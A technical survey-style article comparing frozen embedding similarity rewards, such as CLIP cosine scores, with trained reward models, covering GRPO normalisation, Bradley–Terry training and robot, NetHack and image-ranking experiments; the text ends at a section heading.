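# Frozen embeddings as reward signals, compared with trained reward models

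## How an embedding can act as a reward

In machine learning, a reward signal is a number that represents how good an output is. One way to get this number is to reuse a neural network trained earlier for a general purpose, such as matching images with captions. The network turns an output into a list of numbers called an embedding. The reward is how close that embedding is to the embedding of a reference text, a goal description or an example of success. Developers more commonly train a reward model, a network that learns to score outputs from human judgements of which of two is better. Both scorers produce one number per output and can be used with the same training methods. They differ in where the standard of quality comes from and in how much labelled data and computation it takes to obtain them.

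### What a reward does

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes reinforcement learning as a framework for designing agents "that learn to maximize a scalar reward from experience". The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a robot, the policy maps camera images to motor commands. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The reward is a single number, with no instructions or explanation. The training algorithm makes whatever earned a high reward more probable, so the policy gets better at what the reward measures, whether or not that is what its designers wanted.

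Best-of-n uses the same score without changing the policy. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, name reinforcement learning and this kind of ranking as the two common applications of reward models. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, so doubling or cubing every score doesn't change which answer is chosen. Reinforcement learning is less forgiving because the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too.

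### Embeddings and similarity

An embedding is a vector of numbers that a pretrained network, called an encoder, produces to represent a text, an image or a video. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used embeddings of 2,048 numbers per answer in *Reusing Embeddings*. An encoder is frozen if nobody changes its weights for the task at hand. In the set-up described in *When Does Complexity Conditioning Help a Frozen Sentence Embedding?* (2026), the code calls the encoder only through its public interface and passes no training gradient through it. It needs to encode each sentence only once, and then caches the vector.

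The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Using the cosine as a reward requires a fixed vector, called the anchor, to compare each output with. For text, the anchor is often the embedding of a reference answer that a person or a strong model wrote in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the cosine between the sentence embeddings of the model's output and the reference answer as a reward. For a robot or a game character, the anchor can be the embedding of a sentence describing the goal, which is compared with the embedding of the current camera image using CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and texts in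 one shared space.

What closeness means in such a space depends on how the encoder's developers trained it. CLIP's loss, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it, is low when each image in a batch is more similar to its own caption than to all the other captions in the batch. Most of those other captions are about something else, so topic alone is usually enough to identify the right one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that if the rejected captions come from unrelated images, the ideal score is the pointwise mutual information of image and caption, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. They call this a score of topic association and point out that it can rank an accurate and an inaccurate answer on the same topic equally. Their derivation concerns a reward score with no limits on its form, and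 real encoders pick up much besides topic. Still, it gives a theoretical reason to expect that similarity will be better at detecting what an answer is about than whether it is right.

### How developers train a reward model

A reward model starts from the same raw material. Huo and colleagues describe the common design for language models. The prompt and the answer go together through a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer's last layer yields a vector $h$ at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and a linear layer turns the vector into a single number:

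$$r(x,y)=h_{[x,y]}\cdot w$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $w$ a list of weights as long as $h$. This small final layer is the reward head. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$, of which people preferred $y_a$. The usual training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

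The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability that people prefer $y_a$. Huo and colleagues give an example in which two answers explain what mitochondria do. One is short and accurate, and the other is long and partly wrong. An existing reward model scores them 1.23 and −0.92 respectively. The gap of 2.15 gives a probability of about 0.90 that people prefer the better answer, and a loss of about 0.11. If the two scores were equal, the probability would be 0.50 and the loss 0.69.

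The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so, as Li, Fan and colleagues stress, a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. This does little harm when the scorer only compares answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-n.

### Four grades of training

Two designs fall between a bare similarity and a full reward model, and people describe more than one of the four as "frozen". The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the labelled data are used to change.

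| Scorer | What stays as it was | What the labelled data set | "No additional training"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to an anchor | the encoder | nothing, though somebody must supply the anchor | yes |
| Averages of labelled examples | the encoder | the average embeddings of successes and failures | only if "training" means gradient descent |
| Trained head on a frozen encoder | the encoder | the weights of the head | no |
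| Fully fine-tuned reward model | nothing | the weights of encoder and head | no |

Strictly, only the similarity reward needs "no additional training". Averaging labelled examples involves no gradients and takes one pass over the data, but the averages (centroids) are still estimated from labels, and different labels would give a different scorer. Training a head is ordinary supervised learning on a small scale. The head used by Li, Fan and colleagues has 2,048 weights for their smallest encoder. Sun and colleagues use a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, and say that the language models that usually serve as reward models have between 3 million and 3 billion. Developers typically fine-tune the whole network, training both the transformer and the linear layer on preference data, as Huo and colleagues note.

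A scorer that computes cosine similarity can still use an encoder trained for its task. Under the heading of embedding similarity, Klissarov and colleagues survey systems that use CLIP unchanged and systems whose developers first fine-tuned it on Minecraft videos or robot data. "No training" always refers to the scorer. When a similarity reward is used for reinforcement learning, the policy is trained as much as it would be with any other reward.

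### The anchor is a linear head that nobody trained

For vectors of length one, the cosine is just the dot product. Write $a$ for the anchor and $e(y)$ for the embedding of an output, both scaled to length one, and the similarity reward becomes

$$r(y)=a\cdot e(y)=a_1e_1(y)+a_2e_2(y)+\dots$$

This is the reward head's formula with $a$ in place of $w$. A similarity reward is therefore a linear head whose weights are fixed in advance by the choice of anchor, whereas training fits a reward model's weights to people's choices. Because a reference answer belongs to one prompt, a similarity reward that uses it as the anchor needs new weights for every prompt and cannot score answers to a prompt without a reference. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt and receives the prompt through the embedding.

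A two-dimensional example shows why the weights matter. The first axis represents topic and the second represents correctness. The anchor is the embedding of the reference answer, (0.9, 0.436). One candidate answer is correct but worded differently, with embedding (0.6, 0.8). Another is on topic but wrong, with embedding (0.95, 0.312). All three vectors have length one.

| Answer | Embedding | Similarity to the anchor | Head with weights (0, 1) |
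|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| Wrong, on topic | (0.95, 0.312) | 0.991 | 0.312 |

The anchor scores the wrong answer higher because it puts a weight of 0.9 on topic and only 0.436 on correctness. Relative to the wrong answer, the correct one loses 0.315 on topic and gains only 0.213 on correctness. A head that uses only correctness reverses the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the anchor gives the correct answer a 47% chance of being preferred, and the head gives it 62%.

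Each gradient step on this pair changes the weights by a multiple of the chosen embedding minus the rejected one. Here that difference is (−0.35, 0.488). If the weights start at the anchor, the order flips once they reach about (0.80, 0.57), a turn of roughly ten degrees. A scorer can therefore rank a pair wrongly and need only a slight correction. Training a small head on a frozen encoder relies on the hope that such corrections will be enough.

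The same arithmetic also shows how training can go wrong. The first component of the difference is negative because the wrong answer lies further along that axis, so a head that starts from zero and sees only this pair learns to penalise answers for being on topic. Other pairs, in which the preferred answer is the more relevant one, are needed to cancel the effect. Li, Fan and colleagues prove the general version for a linear head on a frozen encoder with a fixed penalty on large weights: up to a rescaling of the axes, the best weights equal the average difference between chosen and rejected embeddings, with each pair counting in proportion to the probability that the head still misorders it. Any feature that separates the chosen outputs from the rejected ones on average therefore ends up in the reward. In one of their tests, people wrote the chosen captions and a model wrote the rejected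 ones, so the two sets differed in length and style as well as in accuracy. The head trained on them scored 0.36 on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of ranked answer pairs, which is worse than guessing.

The toy case is also easier than real ones because it gives correctness its own axis, while real embeddings have no labelled axes. If an encoder places right and wrong answers in the same region, no weighting of its output can separate them, whether the weights come from an anchor or from training. Only changing the encoder can fix this. Much of the disagreement over frozen encoders is about how often this overlap occurs.

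### What GRPO does to the numbers

Cosines between answers to one prompt and their reference can easily bunch together, since all the answers concern the same subject. A spread from 0.81 to 0.84 looks like a poor signal next to one from 0.1 to 0.4. Whether it is one depends on the training method. Many of the recent experiments with language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) credits the method to Shao and colleagues (2024) and presents it as a form of PPO, an older way of training policies, without PPO's value network, a second model that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO has the policy write a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of its group:

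$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning (*RePO*, 2025).

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
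|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.825 | 0.0112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.818, 0.819, 0.821, 0.822 | 0.82 | 0.00158 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |

The first two groups give identical advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the high level of the similarities and dividing by the standard deviation removes their narrow range, so a narrow range does no harm in itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, state the rule in full. Multiplying all rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the advantages as they were, and the squared advantages add up to $G-1$ in every group without a complete tie. (They use the version of the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$; the table divides by $G$, which makes the sum $G$.)

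The third row shows a problem. Suppose its four answers are equally good and their rewards differ by one or two thousandths only because of incidental wording. GRPO still gives them advantages as large as those in a group with real differences, because it scales the advantages in every group to the same overall size. The effect is most extreme with two outputs per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference, so 0.8301 against 0.8300 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.1.

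*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a simple model in which each reward is the answer's true worth plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the group's rewards is then roughly the variance of true worth plus $\tau^2$, and the share of the update that comes from noise is $\tau^2$ divided by that sum. This share rises toward one as the differences in true worth shrink. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a matching lower bound on the error of the gradient estimate for a single prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving that variance while the noise stays the same doubles the bound.

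Random noise of this kind mostly slows learning, because its sign changes from group to group, but a consistent bias does not average out. If a certain phrasing always lies slightly closer to the anchor, GRPO rewards that phrasing at full strength in every group where nothing else varies. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage": the reward models assign nearly equal scores to similar images, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small gaps, and the policy optimizes for them. Scaling the biased reward down does not help when it is the only reward that differs within the group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports training runs with language-model agents in which the size of an added per-step reward varied over a tenfold range. The advantages showed no trend with that size, and training collapsed at every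 setting.

Pref-GRPO's scorers were trained reward models, and so was the one that Li, Zhang and colleagues used to measure the effect. The problem therefore affects finely graded scores in general, including cosines. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, on 10,000 real chat prompts, once with the division by the standard deviation and once without. Leaving out the division raised the win rate from 48.74% to 52.57% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline system's. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of exactly 0 or 1.

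The recommender experiments of Li, Jiang and colleagues gave more mixed results. They tried a finely graded reward, the share of Reddit users who had named a given title. With per-group division, one run using this reward broke down after about 850 steps. On another model, with a control on output length, training with the same kind of reward went normally, and the division even helped. They conclude that their amplification result describes a worst case.

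*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the variant Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. This is a particular problem for similarity rewards because their narrow range then matters again. A group scored from 0.81 to 0.84 gets advantages a tenth the size of those for a group scored from 0.1 to 0.4, and the developer has to rescale them to compensate. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which Li, Jiang and colleagues also test, avoids this problem. It cancels the overall scale of the cosines and still gives small advantages to a group of answers with nearly equal scores.

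A threshold can also keep meaningless differences in similarity out of the reward. The low-resource language work sets the reward to zero for every similarity $s$ up to a chosen level $\tau$, and to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ above it, so that training does not amplify noise from poor outputs. Here $\tau$ is a cut-off, not the noise variance it denoted earlier. Under GRPO, the rescaling would cancel in any group whose members all clear the threshold. The cut-off would still have an effect, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all zero.

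## Control tasks rewarded by similarity to a description

Kneeling is easy to describe in a sentence, but a formula that rewards a simulated robot for kneeling has to account for the knees, hips, balance and floor. Control tasks are therefore a natural place to try rewarding similarity to a written description. Most of the experiments use CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), whose paired encoders can compare any sentence with any picture. Researchers also use this similarity score to rank generated images.

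Control tasks ask more of a reward than ranking finished answers does. The agent receives a reward at every time step and learns to maximise the discounted sum

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. A reward can be highest in exactly the right final state and still teach badly if it misleads the agent on the way there. Most of the experiments below use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that estimates this sum from stored experience. SAC doesn't rescale rewards within a group as GRPO does.

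### Teaching poses with one sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this reward in its plainest form. The simulator draws the current state $s$ as an image $\psi(s)$. CLIP's image encoder $E_I$ embeds the image, its text encoder $E_T$ embeds the task description $l$, and the reward is the cosine of the two:

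$$R_0(s)=\cos\big(E_T(l),\,E_I(\psi(s))\big)$$

For kneeling, the description is "a humanoid robot kneeling". The program computes its embedding, the anchor, once. CLIP embeds the images in batches as the agent collects experience, and the learning algorithm treats each image's cosine similarity to the anchor as it would a reward from the simulator. The humanoid gets no other reward.

Every picture of the robot resembles that sentence to some degree, whatever the pose, because it shows a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues propose a correction for this, which they call goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot". Write $\mathbf g$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf s$ for the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length one, and $L$ for the straight line through $\mathbf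 b$ and $\mathbf g$. The corrected reward is

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s-\mathbf g\big\|^2$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The formula is easier to read after splitting $\mathbf s$ into $\mathbf p$, the nearest point on the line, and the remainder $\mathbf q=\mathbf s-\mathbf p$, which is perpendicular to it:

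$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\|\mathbf p-\mathbf g\|^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\|\mathbf q\|^2$$

The middle term penalises an image for falling short of the goal along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The last term penalises any other difference between the image and the goal sentence, such as the background or the robot's appearance. The formula reduces to the plain cosine at $\alpha=0$. The last term shrinks to a quarter of its full size at $\alpha=0.5$ and disappears at $\alpha=1$.

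An invented example shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose that the two sentences have a cosine of 0.9 with each other.

| Image | Cosine with goal | Cosine with baseline | Reward at $\alpha=0$ | Reward at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.280 | 0.988 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.998 |

Image A is slightly closer to the goal sentence, but most of that closeness comes from simply showing a humanoid robot. Image B gains more from the word "kneeling". Full projection ranks images by the difference between the two cosines, at least until an image passes the goal along the line. This is equivalent to using a linear head with weights $\mathbf g-\mathbf b$ instead of $\mathbf g$, and both vectors still come from sentences without any training. Full projection may discard something relevant to the task that lies off the line, so Rocamonde and colleagues tune $\alpha$.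 They found most intermediate values better than either extreme.

They began with two standard control tasks, CartPole, in which a cart keeps a pole upright, and MountainCar, in which a car climbs to a flag on a hill. They first removed the rule that ends a CartPole episode when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach balancing, because longer episodes would earn more. Agents rewarded by CLIP still reached 100% success on CartPole at most values of $\alpha$. No agent learned MountainCar with its default graphics, a bare line drawing. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, agents again reached 100% success at most settings.

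Rocamonde and colleagues say the CLIP reward correlates highly with the true reward in these two exercises, and most highly with the correction. They show this in plots but give no coefficient. The plots also show why MountainCar failed. With the default graphics, the reward peaks at roughly the right place but is poorly shaped on the way up the hill. With textures and a strong correction, the reward curve resembles the slope of the hill.

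The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each with the first description the researchers tried.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

One author watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The episodes came from a single saved policy, the one with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. A 100% success rate therefore means that this policy held the pose reliably, but it doesn't show how many of the four runs learned the pose. Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward required no human judgement, so a user without labels could do the same.

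Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. They attribute the other two weak results to CLIP. A robot with crossed arms or with hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and the encoder may not pick up so small a difference. Goal-baseline regularisation, which seems suited to this problem, did not fix any of the three poses, and larger values of $\alpha$ made the results worse.

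Graphics mattered for the humanoid too. With the simulator's original colours and camera position, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view of the robot raised it to 100%. The researchers' explanation is that a realistic rendering is closer to the pictures CLIP learned from. Someone who uses the method on a new task may therefore avoid the work of writing a reward but have to do some work on the graphics instead.

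The size of CLIP made an even larger difference. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the kneeling robot with four versions, with two runs for the human-rated success rates. The three smaller ones gave 0% and the largest, ViT-bigG-14, gave 100%. A separate measure of reward quality improved smoothly over the same range. This was the EPIC distance, which for tasks of this kind is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

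Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a human label that is 1 for images of the goal pose and 0 for all others. A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, and no correlation gives 0.71. The correlation depends on the gap between the average reward in goal states and the average in all other states, relative to the spread of the rewards. It is a poor measure of whether the reward rises as the robot gets closer to the pose. This may partly explain why nobody could have predicted from the smooth curve where kneeling would suddenly become learnable.

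The study shows that similarity to one sentence can be enough to teach a large movement that is visible in a single image. It did not test a trained reward model, so it cannot show how many human comparisons it would have taken to teach the same poses with one, or whether such a model could have taught the crossed arms.

### Small trained layers for a robot arm

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, put a frozen similarity and a lightly trained one side by side on ten tasks from Meta-world, a suite of exercises for a simulated robot arm. The arm has to open a drawer or push an object to a target, for example. The environment's own reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Fu and colleagues add a similarity reward to it with a small weight:

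$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+0.05\,r_t^{\text{VLM}}$$

VLM stands for vision-language model. The main encoder is LIV, a relative of CLIP built for robotics. The method of combining the two rewards comes from earlier work, including *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) by Baumli and colleagues.

FuRL leaves LIV frozen and attaches a small two-layer network to each of its two outputs. The reward is the cosine between the outputs of these networks. Training uses a ranking loss on pairs of images:

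$$\ell(o^+,o^-)=\max\big(0,\;r(o^-)-r(o^+)+\delta\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better image $o^+$ scores higher than the worse image $o^-$ by at least the margin $\delta$. The labels come from the task itself, with images from successful attempts ranked above images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt ranked above earlier ones. Neither comparison is possible before the first success, so FuRL initially ranks failed attempts by how close their frozen embeddings are to that of a goal image, and uses those rankings to train the layers that correct the frozen similarity.

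FuRL also uses a second agent that learns only from the task reward. It takes turns with the main agent within an episode to keep the main agent from staying stuck in one place. Fu and colleagues call this relay, and it is unrelated to the quality of the reward. The table gives the average success rate over the ten tasks at the end of training, with five runs per method.

| Reward and method | Average success |
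|---|---|
| Similarity alone, with or without goal-baseline regularisation | 0% |
| Task reward alone | 37% |
| Task reward + frozen LIV | 28% |
| Task reward + LIV with random, untrained layers | 24% |
| Task reward + frozen LIV + relay | 54% |
| FuRL without the goal image | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the frozen LIV similarity to the success signal lowered the agent's average success rate from 37% to 28%. The rate fell in three tasks (opening a door, a drawer and a window), stayed the same in six and rose in one, where the arm only has to reach a target. Each task had five runs, so a single run can move a task's figure by 20 points, and the average is more reliable than the result for any one task. With CLIP in place of LIV, the average was 38% with the frozen similarity and 70% with FuRL.

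FuRL's 76% is 48 points above frozen LIV. Relay accounts for 26 of those points, and the trained layers and goal image account for the other 22. In a harder version, where the goal position changes between attempts, relay with the frozen encoder reached 57.4% and FuRL reached 64.6%, with standard deviations of 7 and 5 points. The trained layers still seem to help there, but five runs are barely enough to establish a difference of that size. Neither method ever solved the pick-and-place or peg-insertion tasks, which require the arm to grasp something first.

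Fu and colleagues also traced the gripper's path in two tasks under the frozen reward. In both, the arm moved toward a position that looked like the finished task but never touched the handle. When it had to close a window, it moved close to the window. When it had to open a door, it went to where the gripper would be after opening the door.

Such behaviour can be optimal under the reward even when the finished task has the highest similarity. In an invented example, an arm can wait beside a window indefinitely at a similarity of 0.28. To close the window, it must first spend 20 steps at 0.25, because its body blocks the view, and then it stays at 0.30. With $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted sum over a long episode is 5.60 for waiting and 5.36 for closing the window. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 28.0 for waiting and 29.1 for closing. A 0.03 dip in similarity can therefore determine whether finishing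 the task yields more reward than waiting. Even when it does, an agent that explores in small steps may never discover this.

Differences between the tasks probably help explain the gap between the zero for similarity alone and the 100% for kneeling. A pose is fully visible in one image, and the robot can reach it by moving only its own body, while the drawer task requires contact with a handle that takes up a small part of the picture. Rocamonde and colleagues had also changed the graphics and used the largest CLIP available.

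### Preferences from a larger model

A developer without human labels can prompt a large vision-language model to compare images, then train a reward model on its answers. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with several similarity rewards. While the agent practises, its program repeatedly draws two images from the agent's experience and prompts a model to pick the one that better achieves the goal. The model, Gemini-Pro in most tasks and GPT-4V in one, first describes both images in words, then labels one as better or the pair as no different. The program discards pairs labelled as no different. It trains a small image network on the remaining labels with the Bradley–Terry loss and uses the network's score as the reward.

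The seven tasks were CartPole, three Meta-world tasks (opening a drawer, moving a football into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole) and three tasks with soft materials (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water). Each method had five runs. Agents rewarded with similarity scores from CLIP or BLIP-2, another vision-language encoder, solved only CartPole. The trained reward model did better than every similarity reward on every task, and on six of the seven it matched or exceeded a reward model trained on preferences computed from the true reward. Wang and colleagues report these results as learning curves without a table of success rates, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

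RoboCLIP compares a video of the robot's whole attempt with an anchor, using a video encoder trained on clips of human activities. The anchor was originally a video of somebody performing the task, but Wang and colleagues replaced it with a sentence so that all methods had the same information. This version was among the weaker methods and did poorly on all three Meta-world tasks. The original RoboCLIP paper had already reported that text works less well than video. Rocamonde and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work by Cui and colleagues (2022), who used CLIP rewards for robot arms with a goal image but had only limited success with goal descriptions. These rewards may therefore be weak partly because a sentence specifies the result in far less detail than a picture or a video.

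RL-VLM-F also differs from CLIP in two ways at once, because it trains a reward model and uses the judgements of a much larger model that can describe images. One of the baselines helps to separate these two differences. Wang and colleagues had the same large model score single images from 0 to 1, then trained a reward model of the same design on those scores. In all seven tasks, it did worse than the reward model trained on preferences. For the drawer, it scored every image as zero, probably because most of its training scores were zero. Training a reward model therefore does not guarantee a usable reward, even when the judgements come from a capable model.

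Along a perfect demonstration, the successful reward model's score was noisy and had many local dips, although in two of the three Meta-world tasks it was highest when the task was most complete. The CLIP and BLIP-2 scores were also noisy, and followed the true progress less closely. The agent evidently needs a reward that gets the broad trend right. The large model's verdicts supplied that trend because they were right more often than wrong, and were more accurate when the two images differed more in true progress.

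### Word vectors in NetHack

The anchor and the output can also both be text. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses NetHack, a dungeon game that reports events in short messages, such as the discovery of a hidden passage. The paper's system, ONI, sends some of these messages to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, which labels each one as helpful or unhelpful for progress in the game. One version of ONI stores the labels in a table and looks them up. Another trains a classifier on them, which can also score messages the language model has not labelled. A third trains on the language model's preferences between pairs of messages.

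The similarity baseline, ELLM-BoW, represents each text by its word vectors, ignoring word order, and rewards the agent when a message lies close to a description of a goal. Zheng and colleagues ran every method five times, for two billion game steps each time, on the game score and on three tasks that give a reward only at the end, such as finding a character deep in the dungeon. Agents without any added reward failed completely on those three tasks. ELLM-BoW performed close to ONI and to Motif, an older system with a reward model trained on language-model preferences. ELLM-BoW failed completely without an additional bonus computed within each episode, which ONI and Motif also use.

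This is the best result for a frozen similarity against trained scorers in these control experiments. NetHack probably made it easier. Zheng and colleagues note that the agents stay in the early part of the game, where the same few encouraging messages recur. For the same reason, ONI's table of labels did nearly as well as its classifier. When the researchers kept only one label in a hundred, the table's performance dropped sharply, while the classifier's stayed about the same.

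A second test exposed a limit of the word vectors. Zheng and colleagues gave the agents one of two opposite goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" or "kill monsters but do not collect gold". With ELLM-BoW, the two agents behaved almost identically, whereas with ONI, one concentrated on gold and the other on fighting. The two goals consist of the same seven words, so any encoder that ignores word order gives them the same vector. The two ELLM-BoW agents therefore have the same anchor and the same reward.

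A sentence encoder accounts for word order and might have distinguished the two goals. Zheng and colleagues tried one for their baseline, but it slowed training from 28,000 to 1,400 game frames per second, even when the program reused stored embeddings. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about bags of words than about similarity rewards in general.

### Robot reward models since 2025

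In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the comparison with newer methods. Their system, ERL-VLM, uses Gemini-1.5-Pro to rate single images or short sequences in words such as "bad", "average" and "good", and trains a reward model on the ratings. They compared it with CLIP, the text version of RoboCLIP, RL-VLM-F and the environment's own reward on three Meta-world tasks and on 20 household tasks from ALFRED, a simulated kitchen in which an agent picks up, cools or washes objects. They ran each method three times.

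ERL-VLM did best in six of the seven comparisons (three Meta-world tasks and four groups of ALFRED tasks). The two similarity rewards gave the agents a useful signal, but the agents' success rates fluctuated throughout training, which Luu and colleagues attribute to noise in the similarities. These results, like those of the earlier comparison, are reported as learning curves. Both similarity rewards did better than Wang and colleagues had reported, even though the CLIP baseline used Wang and colleagues' code. Wang and colleagues probably overstated how badly the frozen rewards do.

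RL-VLM-F, which also trains its reward model, matched ERL-VLM at opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in ALFRED. Luu and colleagues attribute the ALFRED result to the small number of comparisons. All methods that queried Gemini had a budget of 1,500 queries for the 20 tasks, or 75 per task, and one preference between two sequences carries less information than a list of ratings. In their own system, ERL-VLM, some training batches contained only bad examples because most early attempts by an untrained agent are bad, and the reward model then learned to give every example the same rating. Drawing examples from every rating class for each batch and using a loss that better tolerates wrong labels improved the results. A similarity reward avoids these problems because it uses no labels.

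In ALFRED, the images pass through a frozen ResNet-18, a standard image encoder that the policy also uses, before they reach ERL-VLM's reward model. ERL-VLM trains a scorer on top of this frozen encoder, so its advantage over CLIP does not come from fine-tuning the encoder. Frozen encoders are common in robotics, where they supply input features rather than the reward. In their tests on a real robot arm, Luu and colleagues used R3M, an image encoder for robotics, to turn each camera image into 512 numbers for the policy, while a separate network supplied the reward. The trained policy opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, against 37% with a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23% with plain imitation. These tests did not include a similarity reward.

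*Preference VLM* (2025) argues that the frozen cosine is too coarse for fine-grained tasks such as manipulation, and that fine-tuning on human feedback is essential. Its plot of the reward along an expert's demonstration supports the first claim. The curve captures some of the progress but doesn't follow it fully, which agrees with what Fu and colleagues found along their own expert demonstration. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, because FuRL improved its reward with labels from the task itself and ERL-VLM with ratings from another model. Neither needed human feedback on the robot's behaviour.

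Human preferences do allow criteria that a description of the end state leaves out, such as how carefully the robot handled a plate. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, criticise other recent reward models, including Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward, for measuring only progress towards finishing the task. In their own method, people watch two attempts, name the criteria that seem relevant, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better attempt on each. For an attempt with observations $o_1,\dots,o_T$ and a criterion $l$, the reward model adds up a score for every stage:

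$$r(\tau,l)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}g(o_{1:i},l)$$

The network $g$ takes as input the criterion as text and everything the robot has observed so far, and it is trained on the human choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. It learns from these choices how to combine the text and the observations into a score, whereas CLIP combines a text and an image with a fixed formula, the cosine of their embeddings. The full history matters for criteria like carefulness, because a plate that the robot dropped and one that it set down gently can look the same in the final image.

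Across four tasks on a real robot, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Each method made 20 attempts at each task. None of the five baselines uses similarity between frozen embeddings, so the figure measures what separate criteria add over a single overall preference or a plain success signal. In a simulated task of sorting two objects into containers, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 73% or 79% for a reward model trained on overall preferences, depending on how many comparisons it received. Methods that learned only from demonstrations and success signals succeeded at most 17% of the time.

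One baseline also used the new reward model and differed only in how the policy learned from it. It averaged the scores over all criteria and used the averages to weight the examples that the policy imitated. Its success rate on the same sorting task was 18%. The winning policy, which reached 84%, received the separate scores as an input during training, and the researchers then set that input to high scores. The gap between the two training methods was wider than the gap between the two kinds of preference.

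## Ranking generated images before and after preference training

In the robot experiments, the frozen and trained scorers usually differed in encoder, labels and network design at once. The comparison is cleaner for generated images, because several groups trained CLIP further on people's choices between images, then tested the original and the further-trained version on the same pairs. In this setting, the scorer ranks finished images that a text-to-image generator made from the same written prompt.

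### The same formula with new weights

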